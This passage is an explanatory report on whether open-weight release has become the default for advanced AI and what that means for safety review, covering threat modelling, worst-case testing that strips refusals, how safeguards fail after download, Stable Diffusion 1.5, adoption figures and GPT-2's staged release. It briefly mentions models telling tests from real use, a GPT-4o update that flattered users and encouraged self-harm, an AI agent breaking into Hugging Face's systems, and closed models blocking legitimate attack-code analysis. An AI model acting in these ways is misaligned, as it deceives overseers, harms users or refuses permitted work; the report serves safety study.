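# Whether open release has become the default for advanced AI, and what that means for safety review before release

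## What open release means and what a safety review before release does

Open release means publishing a trained AI model's parameters, called weights, for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns a question into an answer or a caption into a picture. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run or change the model without its developer's help or knowledge. In a safety review before release, a developer, or sometimes a government, uses tests and outside checks to decide whether a model may be released and in what form. Open release leaves the least room for mistakes in that review because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

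### From closed to open

Several forms of release lie between keeping a model secret and publishing everything about it, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) treats them as a gradient.

| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Anything, including deletion |
| App or API (a connection through which other software uses the model) | Answers from a model on the developer's servers | Filter, monitor, ban users, change or withdraw the model |
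| Structured access | Use of the model for approved people, under conditions | The same, and choose who gets in |
| Open weights | Files to download, run and modify | Stop offering the files, publish a successor |
| Open source in the strict sense | Weights, code and enough information about the data to study and rebuild the model, under a licence that allows free use | The same as with open weights |

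The important line is between the third row and the fourth. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, draws it where weights become public, because the developer can no longer intervene after that. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. (The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer with a stake in the subject because it publishes open weights itself.) The reason for staged release is that a release cannot be undone. The developer gives more people access, or publishes larger versions, step by step and looks for harm in between, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019.

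Engineers have also proposed technical options between closed and open release, such as split deployment, where part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest stays on the developer's server. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this could be a step before full release, though researchers do not yet know how many resources an attacker would need to reconstruct the missing part of a large model.

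People commonly call any downloadable model "open source", but the name is wrong for most of them. In ordinary software, a programmer needs the source code to understand a program and rebuild it. Model weights are more like the finished program, because users can run and alter them but cannot see from them how the developer made the model. Tse and colleagues point out that most of these releases leave out the training datasets and the training pipeline, which makes them open-weight. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers need the training data to check whether a model has amplified a bias in it, or whether the model scored well on an examination because the questions were in it. An open-weight licence may also forbid certain uses or users, but such terms are hard to enforce and easy for a malicious user to ignore.

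A model that is free to download can still be too expensive for many people to run. In early 2025 Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the graphics processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open-weight language model, cost at least $200,000, not including servers. Smaller models derived from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. Because of the cost, many users of the largest open models rent hardware or use a hosting company, so someone other than the developer can see some of what they do.

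### What open weights are good for

Outsiders can examine an open-weight model in ways that a chat window does not permit. Some work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, requires the weights. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model near the frontier, meaning the highest general capability available at the time. Open weights also make experiments easier to repeat, because a downloaded copy does not change. Kapoor and colleagues note that closed developers regularly retire old models, which makes results that depended on those models impossible to check.

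Privacy is a second benefit, and it is decisive for some users. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records or client data to anyone. Running a model locally also works where the internet connection is poor. Developers can adapt the model to a language or a profession that a large company has no commercial reason to serve. They can also set their own rules for its behaviour, whereas the developer of a closed model sets them for everybody.

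Open release saves money partly because users don't have to repeat the work of training. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 family would have cost around $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices, and anyone who downloaded the models got them already trained. The evidence that open models are cheaper to use is more mixed. Solaiman and colleagues listed DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model, at $1.10 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), against $30 for GPT-4 and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both closed. But Llama 3.1 405B, also open-weight, cost $16.

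Security teams can also inspect open-weight models, adapt them and run them on their own systems to find software flaws or respond to a break-in. Tse and colleagues value the independence this gives security teams from a few closed providers. Zhang is more doubtful that the balance favours defenders, because an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender has to guard every opening, and because defenders hesitate to install unreliable AI tools in the systems most worth attacking. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards an advantage for offence, at least in the short term.

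The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, acknowledges that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. A safety review before release has to determine whether they do for a particular model.

### The steps of a review

No single procedure for safety review has become standard. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight AI across the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found large disparities in safety practice between developers and no commonly adopted standards. The more careful reviews still follow roughly the same order. Some steps work equally well for open and closed models, while others assume that the developer will still control the model after release.

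Reviewers begin with threat modelling, which means working out who might do harm with the model, to whom, and through what sequence of actions. Nearly all the published safety policies of large developers cover cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Many also set red lines in advance, meaning findings that would stop a release. None of this requires control over the model after release, but the answers depend on how the model is released. A company that offers an API can plan for the users it admits. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor, from ordinary users who depend on other people's tools up to organisations with resources like the developer's own, and published weights reach all four. These actors can also supply one another, as when a skilled team strips the safeguards from a model and posts the result for people with no skill to download.

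The next step is capability testing, for which Zhang describes three main methods. Automated assessments give the model large sets of questions or tasks. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model. Uplift trials compare how well people perform a task with and without the model. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at Mila in Montreal, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that the available tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Another difficulty is that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The tests take place before release and don't require the developer to control the model afterwards. Interpreting the results does depend on that control, because a closed developer may test the product as customers will use it, with filters running, and count those filters as protection.

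People can remove the protections from an open-weight model, so a worst-case test measures what the model could do after a capable misuser had modified it. Under secure conditions, testers remove the model's refusals, try to strengthen its dangerous abilities, and run the capability tests again. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary testing gives only a lower bound on the worst behaviour a model is capable of, and that testing with modification gives a better estimate of the upper bound. It is still an estimate because testers cannot feasibly try every modification, and Casper and colleagues report that safeguards that withstand one kind often fail against another. A developer can do this testing before releasing the model, although *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) finds limited precedent for it.

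A dangerous ability matters less if everyone already has access to it. Hence the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor and colleagues propose to assess it in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
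4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could meet the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for it, defenders had them too, and there was no evidence of attackers succeeding with open models. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for decades, but users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, after which anyone could produce the pictures on a laptop. They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six of them, so those six neither demonstrated an added risk nor ruled one out.

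Their conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and needs rechecking before it is applied to current models. Zhang records that by spring 2026 Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its cybersecurity abilities. The method also has a weakness that better data will not fix. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each one passes the comparison and then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues warn that these small increases can add up to a large one, and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

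Outside testing guards against a developer's mistakes and its interest in a favourable result. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, attaches particular importance to full-access audits of open-weight models, in which auditors receive the weights and can modify the model. Publishing the weights makes this kind of examination easy for everyone, and some flaws will be found only then. But an audit can change the decision to release only if it takes place before the weights are published.

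Tse and colleagues use the combined findings to decide on release, sorting models into three zones. A model in the green zone may be released with open weights if the risk stays broadly acceptable even for versions that someone has deliberately made more dangerous. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, it suspends the release. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one, because the developer of a closed model can use account checks and filters to reduce some of the risk. Their thresholds also depend on how well society can withstand the harm at the time, which is sensible but leaves a good deal to judgement.

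The safety review of a closed model continues after release with monitoring and correction, which are possible only because the developer still controls the model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT. External evaluation after the release found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, which OpenAI could not have rolled back in this way.

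### What stops working after a download

Filters that check a user's request or the model's reply are separate programs, so a person who runs the weights on their own computer can leave the filters out. The developer cannot ban users, because they don't need accounts, or monitor use, because it no longer sees the requests. If it publishes a corrected version, people who have the old one can keep using it.

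Trained refusals, by contrast, are part of the weights, so every copy includes them. But further training can remove them, and the UK AI Security Institute's researchers describe this as quick and cheap with current methods. A user can even remove them by accident while training the model on harmless material for some other purpose. Developers are looking for more durable safeguards, and the most promising so far is keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

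Safeguards on closed models can fail too. Users find prompts that get round refusals, and some closed developers sell customisation services that can weaken the safeguards in much the same way. Kapoor and colleagues therefore caution against assuming that a closed release is safe in itself. However, a closed developer has the advantage of being able to respond when safeguards fail. An open developer can slow the spread of the files by no longer offering them, and can ask companies that host the model to watch for abuse, but it cannot control private copies.

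### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, shows how little a withdrawal achieves. Its makers trained it on pictures from LAION-5B, a public index of billions of images and captions from the web. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* announced that the index included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. The full report, Thiel (2023), *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, counted 3,226 suspected items, of which outside bodies had validated 1,008, according to 404 Media. The Stanford researchers wrote, in a passage that appears in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned*, that a model can combine the concepts of children and sexual activity without training on such images, but that the images probably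 still had some influence.

The organisation behind the index took it down at once, but the model stayed up for another eight months. The company Runway removed it from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, in late August 2024, as ABC News reported in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of material it no longer maintained and did not mention the Stanford findings, although a researcher at Berkeley had asked the company days earlier why the model was still available.

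A year later Transformer, in *The problem with DeepSeek* (2025), wrote that the model still circulated widely. Hugging Face still offers copies. Its *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* was online in August 2026, with download instructions and a notice that it mirrors Runway's deprecated original. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes itself as an archival re-upload made after Runway took its page down. Neither page shows how many people use the copies, so Transformer is the only source here for the claim that they circulate widely. The model card also says that users should run the model with a "Safety Checker", a separate program that screens finished pictures, but a downloader can leave it out.

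Releasing a safer model did not take the older one out of use. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022 after filtering adult content from its training data, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* links that filtering to less sexual use of the newer model. But people who wanted the old abilities could keep the old model, and *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) finds many such unfiltered models still readily available. Users sometimes organise to keep models available. When Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people, its users began downloading them and reposting them elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a channel with hundreds of members who were still archiving the models.

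## How common open release is, and why developers choose it

Developers and hobbyists have published the weights of millions of models, even though they cannot take them back. Whether that makes open release the default depends on what the word means, and it can mean at least four things:

- Most models are open-weight.
- Most use of AI runs on open-weight models.
- Leading developers publish the weights of their best models.
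- A developer has to justify keeping a model closed, and does not have to justify publishing it.

Open-weight models are plentiful, and they now process most of the text on at least one large routing service. But the strongest models are closed, and people disagree about whether developers need to justify releasing a model's weights or withholding them.

### How many models are open

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* puts the number of models on the site at more than 3 million. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes a report Hugging Face published in August 2026, gives 2.96 million, up from 2.43 million in January. The technology analyst firm theCUBE Research gives the same figures.

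These totals cannot show that most models are open, because the site does not include closed models. They also count every adapted or compressed copy as a separate model. For example, the site holds 28,531 versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, but the Qwen team published only 54 of them. According to the AI Wire, 85.6% of models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. In March, Hugging Face (2026) estimated that only about half had fewer than 200, but it also found that a very small share of models accounted for nearly all downloads.

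RedMonk, an analyst firm that follows software developers, tracks both open and closed models, so its list can be used to estimate what share is open. Its essay *How to Think About Open Weight Models* reports that 51% of the 96 models it was tracking in 2026 were open "in some fashion". That figure depends on which models RedMonk chose to track, and "in some fashion" is loose enough to cover licences with heavy restrictions. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* adds a similar caution about the large totals, since a model can be publicly available without being open in any meaningful way.

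### How much use runs on open models

Downloads come closer to measuring use, but Hugging Face records one whenever a person or a program requests a model's files. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that the count can therefore overstate or understate use. An automated test that fetches a model every night adds a download each time, while a company that serves all its customers from one downloaded copy adds only one.

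Total downloads are weak evidence about advanced AI because small, old models get the most downloads. The AI Wire reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and models with more than 100 billion for 1%. None of the 25 most downloaded models dates from 2026, and 13 date from 2022. A small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare passages, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. All of Google's models together had 418 million in 2026, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026).

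They are more useful for comparing countries, as long as the reader checks which models are counted. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, covers 851,000 models of every kind, and The Decoder reproduced its download table that year. Lambert and Brand track only about 1,500 language models, excluding image generators and small components such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The table below shows results from *Economies of Open Intelligence* in the middle column and from Lambert and Brand on the right.

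| Origin of the model | Models of all kinds, 2025 | Main language models, November 2023 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2.7 billion (44%) | 1.15 billion (56%) |
| United States | 1.7 billion (28%) | 723 million (36%) |
| Europe | 382 million (6%), adding up five countries | 163 million (8%) |
| Individual users | 851 million (14%) | Not a separate group |
| International or online groups | 439 million (7%) | Not a separate group |

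Lambert and Brand date China's lead to late July 2025, and it comes largely from one company. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads they counted. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Mistral. American models look stronger when Lambert and Brand adjust for size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times their target downloads for models of that size, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its target.

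Alibaba announced in August 2026 that its open models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Rai does not report how the downloads were counted. The total is hard to reconcile with Lambert and Brand's figure of 154 million for February, a monthly rate that would give less than a billion over six months. Downloads may have risen steeply, or Alibaba may be including other sites and adapted versions.

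Token counts measure how much work models do, not just how often people download them. OpenRouter, a service that lets software send requests to models from many developers, ranks those models by the tokens they process there in its *LLM Rankings*. In the week to 22 November 2026, six of the top nine models were Chinese. Together they processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

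Such weekly reports need careful reading. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported 87 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones in one October week, out of a total of 172 trillion. The two figures add up to only 106 trillion, so the comparison evidently leaves out many less popular models. Not all Chinese models are open-weight, either, since Alibaba has sold some of its strongest only through an API. Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. This shows Chinese open models displacing American open models, but it doesn't measure the use of open models relative to closed ones.

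Vercel, a company that hosts websites, runs a similar service called AI Gateway and reports figures for open and closed models separately. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that open-weight models processed 56% of the tokens on AI Gateway in August 2026, up from 13% in April. They accounted for 14% of customers' spending, while Anthropic alone accounted for 64%. These shares imply that open-weight tokens cost about an eighth as much as closed-model tokens on average.

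Neither service represents the whole market. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, a French analysis of a year of OpenRouter data, warns that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or through the big cloud providers. OpenAI never ranked first on OpenRouter that year, which JDN attributes to customers using OpenAI's own API. People who use a routing service can switch models easily, so they are probably quicker than others to try a cheap one. But neither service records the use of models that people run on their own machines. The open share of all AI use is therefore unknown.

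The token figures do show that many people use open-weight models without downloading anything. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and RedMonk considers it impractical to run locally, so most of its users depend on a hosting company. The host's filters can protect against casual misuse, but not against an attacker who can afford to rent hardware and run the model without them.

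### What leading developers do with their best models

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its data from May 2026 show a clear division between American and Chinese developers.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 159 | API |
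| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | February 2026 | 157 | API |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | April 2026 | 156 | API |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | 155 | API |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | 152 | Open weights |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | April 2026 | 150 | Open weights |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 146 | Open weights |

Epoch also estimates how many months open-weight models are behind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it takes the open-weight model with the highest score at that time and finds the latest date on which the overall record-holder was not significantly better than that model. The lag is the time between the two dates, and Epoch averages it over the period.

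The words "significantly better" matter because every score is an estimate. Epoch randomly resamples its test results many times and recalculates the scores each time. It counts the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an earlier record-holder if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

By this method, open models lagged by an average of four months, or eight ECI points. The 5% rule can count an open model as having caught up with a closed model that scored higher. Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5), and it could still count as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

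Epoch gives two more reasons the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because open-weight developers tune their models more heavily for public tests. Leading closed developers also do not always release their most capable models, so the index can miss them.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, from October 2025, found that open models lagged by an average of three months and about seven points. That average covers almost three years, starting in January 2023, while the later one covers five months, so the increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. Benchmark results from the summer of 2026 are also mixed. RedMonk notes that Kimi K3 matched Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on one general index but came tenth on another that tests practical tasks.

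The gap appears to be longer in cyberattack skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber tests. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, had estimated a lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on narrow tasks, but only Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on longer simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in this field than the strongest closed American models.

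AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, which suggests that the gap was narrowing. Epoch's later figure does not confirm this, but AISI and Epoch used different tests. Either way, defenders have some months after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model before it appears in one that anyone can download. Open-weight models can be dangerous despite this lag. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

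Chinese companies made open weights their usual practice in 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January. Hugging Face's count of releases on its site shows that Baidu went from none in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each released eight to nine times as many as before. Baidu and MiniMax had previously favoured closed models. Epoch, however, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. By September 2026, according to RedMonk, Alibaba had opened Qwen 3.8-Max, but only the small version had a standard open-source licence, and the large one had commercial restrictions. Moonshot also set stricter terms for Kimi K3 than for K2.

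The leading American developers mostly publish smaller models and sell access to their best ones. Google released the open-weight Gemma 4 in April 2026 but offers Gemini through an API. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, which scored nine ECI points higher. Meta, once the best-known Western publisher of large open models, kept Muse Spark closed. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the flagship models OpenAI and Anthropic launched in September 2026, are also closed. In Europe, Mistral has published many smaller models but offered Mistral Medium 3 only through an API in 2025, according to Epoch's data.

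RedMonk names Nvidia's Nemotron and the start-up Thinking Machines' Inkling as two American exceptions among the larger open models of 2026. But the AI Wire reports that most American open releases with more than 100 billion parameters build on Chinese models.

RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers have often taken a hundred days or more, when they published at all. In the early years these delays were mostly for safety reviews, but RedMonk thinks they are now more often for commercial reasons. A developer that offers the model on its own servers in the meantime could still use the delay to look for misuse.

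### Which choice needs a justification

Researchers long treated openness as normal. RedMonk notes that AlexNet, an influential 2012 image-recognition model, was released with its weights, as was OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018. OpenAI gave reasons for withholding GPT-2 the following year, including the fear that people would use it to flood the internet with spam.

In business, a company that wants to release a model openly usually has to explain how the release will indirectly pay for itself. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud division AWS, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

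Politicians who want to restrict open models have met strong resistance. In late July 2026, less than a week after the release of Kimi K3, the White House suggested banning American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded with an open letter against restrictions on open models. By RedMonk's account, 235 companies had signed by the end of the week, including Google and OpenAI, which joined a day late. Anthropic was not on the first list and did not join when Google and OpenAI did. Many of the signatories make money from open models, so the letter is better evidence of their interests than of a general expectation of open release.

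Specialists in AI safety tend to expect more of developers that release their models openly. Tse and colleagues, for example, set a lower danger threshold for open-weight models. Some developers have begun to accept that they should justify a release, and DeepSeek published its conditions for open release in December 2026. These groups do not share a single default expectation.

### Why developers publish weights

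RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model", which fairly describes what most companies are doing. Research institutes are the main exception. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes its training data as well as its weights so that others can study and build on the work (Ai2, 2026). Hobbyists also share much of their work out of custom, but they mostly adapt models that a company has paid to train, and the company needs another reason to give them away.

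One such reason is that the company is behind. A developer with the second-best model gives up less revenue by publishing it than the leader would, and gains attention it could not easily buy. The Chinese turn to open release after R1 fits this explanation. So do Moonshot's stricter terms for K3, introduced as its models approached the best closed ones. Alibaba's decision to open a model it had previously kept closed fits less well. RedMonk suggests more simply that developers retreat from openness because they are unsure how to earn money from open models.

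Open release also attracts other developers, who adapt the model and build products on it. Rai describes a cycle in which wider adoption leads to more adapted versions, which bring in new users. In the clearest case, Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of newly adapted models on Hugging Face rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. American start-ups take part too. For example, the coding company Cursor made its Composer model by further training a large Chinese one, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

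This advantage may not last. Meta's share of new adaptations peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face, so a company has to keep releasing models to keep developers.

Low prices help a newcomer win customers from an established rival. According to RedMonk, Kimi K3 costs about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and a third as much as Claude Fable 5. JDN checked whether free offers explained the rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter and found that free models made up only about 10% of the traffic. Price doesn't fully explain the models' popularity, however. DeepSeek raised its API prices significantly in mid-August 2026, and its V4.1 Flash was still the most used model on OpenRouter in October, according to the Global Times. Open weights also limit how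 far a developer can raise prices, because another company may be able to host the same model for less.

Some companies make their money by selling what customers need to run a model. Nvidia and its competitor AMD each published more than 200 open models in the first eight months of 2026, more than any other company, and the AI Wire says they use these models to demonstrate their chips. Nvidia earns money when customers buy its hardware to run open models, whoever trained them. IBM sells consulting and software to companies that use its Granite models. Alibaba offers Qwen through its cloud service, including in Southeast Asia and Africa, which Rai says gives it a reach that many rivals lack. For such companies, a free model advertises what they sell, and they can afford to release it even if the model itself never makes a profit.

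Customers also want control over the models they depend on, for reasons beyond the privacy needs of hospitals and banks. Rai mentions a brief ban in the summer of 2026 on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 from outside the United States. A foreign company that relied on the closed model had no way to keep using it, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems that year, the company tried to use leading closed models to analyse the attack code. Their safeguards blocked the work, so it finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

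Governments share this wish. South Korea started a programme in mid-2025 to help five organisations, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, build competitive models at home. Hugging Face says Switzerland and several EU-funded projects have similar aims. Open weights suit such programmes because public bodies can train a model further on local data and run it on domestic hardware under their own laws.

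In China, state support goes further. RedMonk argues that the government has chosen open-weight models to help it lead the world in AI by 2030, and that it helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai through sources such as an $8 billion national investment fund. RedMonk does not break the money down by company, so it is unclear how many of these models would exist without it. Developers that rely on this support may also find it harder to keep releasing open models if the government changes its policy.

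### Why developers keep weights closed

The most obvious reason to keep a model's weights closed is revenue. Anthropic has taken at least 61% of spending on Vercel's service every month since December 2025, even as open models overtook closed ones in volume. If it published its weights, any hosting company could sell the same model without paying to train it. OpenAI and Anthropic also have investors who, by RedMonk's estimate, value them at close to a trillion dollars, and who expect profits to match.

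A second commercial worry is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Companies often do this with their own models, and Google made Gemma from Gemini this way. American developers accuse Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission, though RedMonk calls these accusations unsubstantiated. A competitor can distil a closed model through its API, but the owner can at least detect suspicious use and close the account. According to RedMonk, this fear partly explains American developers' growing reluctance to publish weights.

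Misuse is the reason most relevant to a safety review. It was Anthropic's stated reason for withholding its Mythos model, and the company has consistently said its main objection to open weights is the lack of safeguards. RedMonk thinks the company sincerely believes this but notes that it also has a commercial interest in saying so. Both motives favor a closed release, so outsiders cannot tell from the release alone how much the safety review influenced the decision.

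## GPT-2 and LLaMA: staged release and restricted access to weights

Fear of misuse was also OpenAI's stated reason for holding back GPT-2 in February 2019. The company released the model in four stages over nine months and looked for harm between releases. Four years later, Meta tried to limit the same risk by giving the weights of its LLaMA models only to researchers who applied for them, but it lost control of the weights within about a week.

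### GPT-2's four releases

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. The largest version could continue a short prompt for several paragraphs, although it needed a few tries to produce a good result and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. People could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI feared that a model would make it much cheaper.

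The company therefore published only the smallest version in February, with code for generating text from it. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It promised to discuss the decision again in six months but did not yet announce a schedule of releases. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its position in May and began to speak of a "staged release".

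| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Code for generating text, a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release, a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

(OpenAI's first announcements give slightly lower counts for the three smaller models, such as 117 million for the smallest.)

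OpenAI expected the larger versions to be more useful for misuse because they wrote more coherently. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company used what it learned from the smaller models to decide about the larger ones. In May, for example, it judged the 355-million-parameter version much less risky than the full model and thought many others could already train something similar.

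### What OpenAI and its partners studied between steps

OpenAI gave four universities and research centres access to the larger versions of GPT-2 before the public had them. Some partners signed an agreement and received the model, while others used it through a secure interface. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing after the model was trained further. The work at Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was more directly relevant to misuse.

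Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell asked people whether they believed news stories that GPT-2 had written. The model continued the opening of a real New York Times article 20 times, and the researchers picked the three or four most readable results. Readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article. Because a propagandist who wants thousands of stories can't pick each one by hand, Kreps and McCain repeated the study with a script that screened out obvious faults. They also found that readers often noticed mistakes and explained them away.

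In this second study, people gave the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small last increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. This is an early use of marginal risk, with the weakness that Tse and colleagues later described. In November, OpenAI was measuring the full model's risk against a baseline that it had raised itself by releasing the 774-million model in August. That release accounted for 0.65 of the 0.84 points between the 355-million model and the full model.

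The Middlebury researchers deliberately modified GPT-2 to see whether it would produce extremist writing. They collected four sets of texts (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist), trained a copy of the model further on each, and checked whether the output matched the ideology. It did, and the models picked up the ideology relatively quickly. This was close to what reviewers now call a worst-case test, although the team was looking for propaganda and did not try to find the most harmful thing the model could do.

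OpenAI built its own detectors, and the best one recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time. That is too low for a large website. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of human writing, a site with a million genuine posts a day will have 50,000 of them flagged. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Further training also made the model's text harder to detect. After OpenAI trained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of its simple detector fell to 76%.

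OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly after the first news reports, but little sign that they were able to do it. The discussion had declined by mid-May. In November, OpenAI had still found no code, instructions or cases of misuse, only discussion of how the model might help with spam and phishing.

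Solaiman and colleagues sort possible misusers into three groups: unskilled people, programmers who could build a tool such as a spam bot, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers. The well-funded groups had the most means and motive to misuse GPT-2, but they do not plan in public forums, so this search was unlikely to find them. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that several governments had experimented with the model. The search provides decent evidence that amateurs were not a near-term threat, but almost none about states.

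### Why OpenAI published the full model

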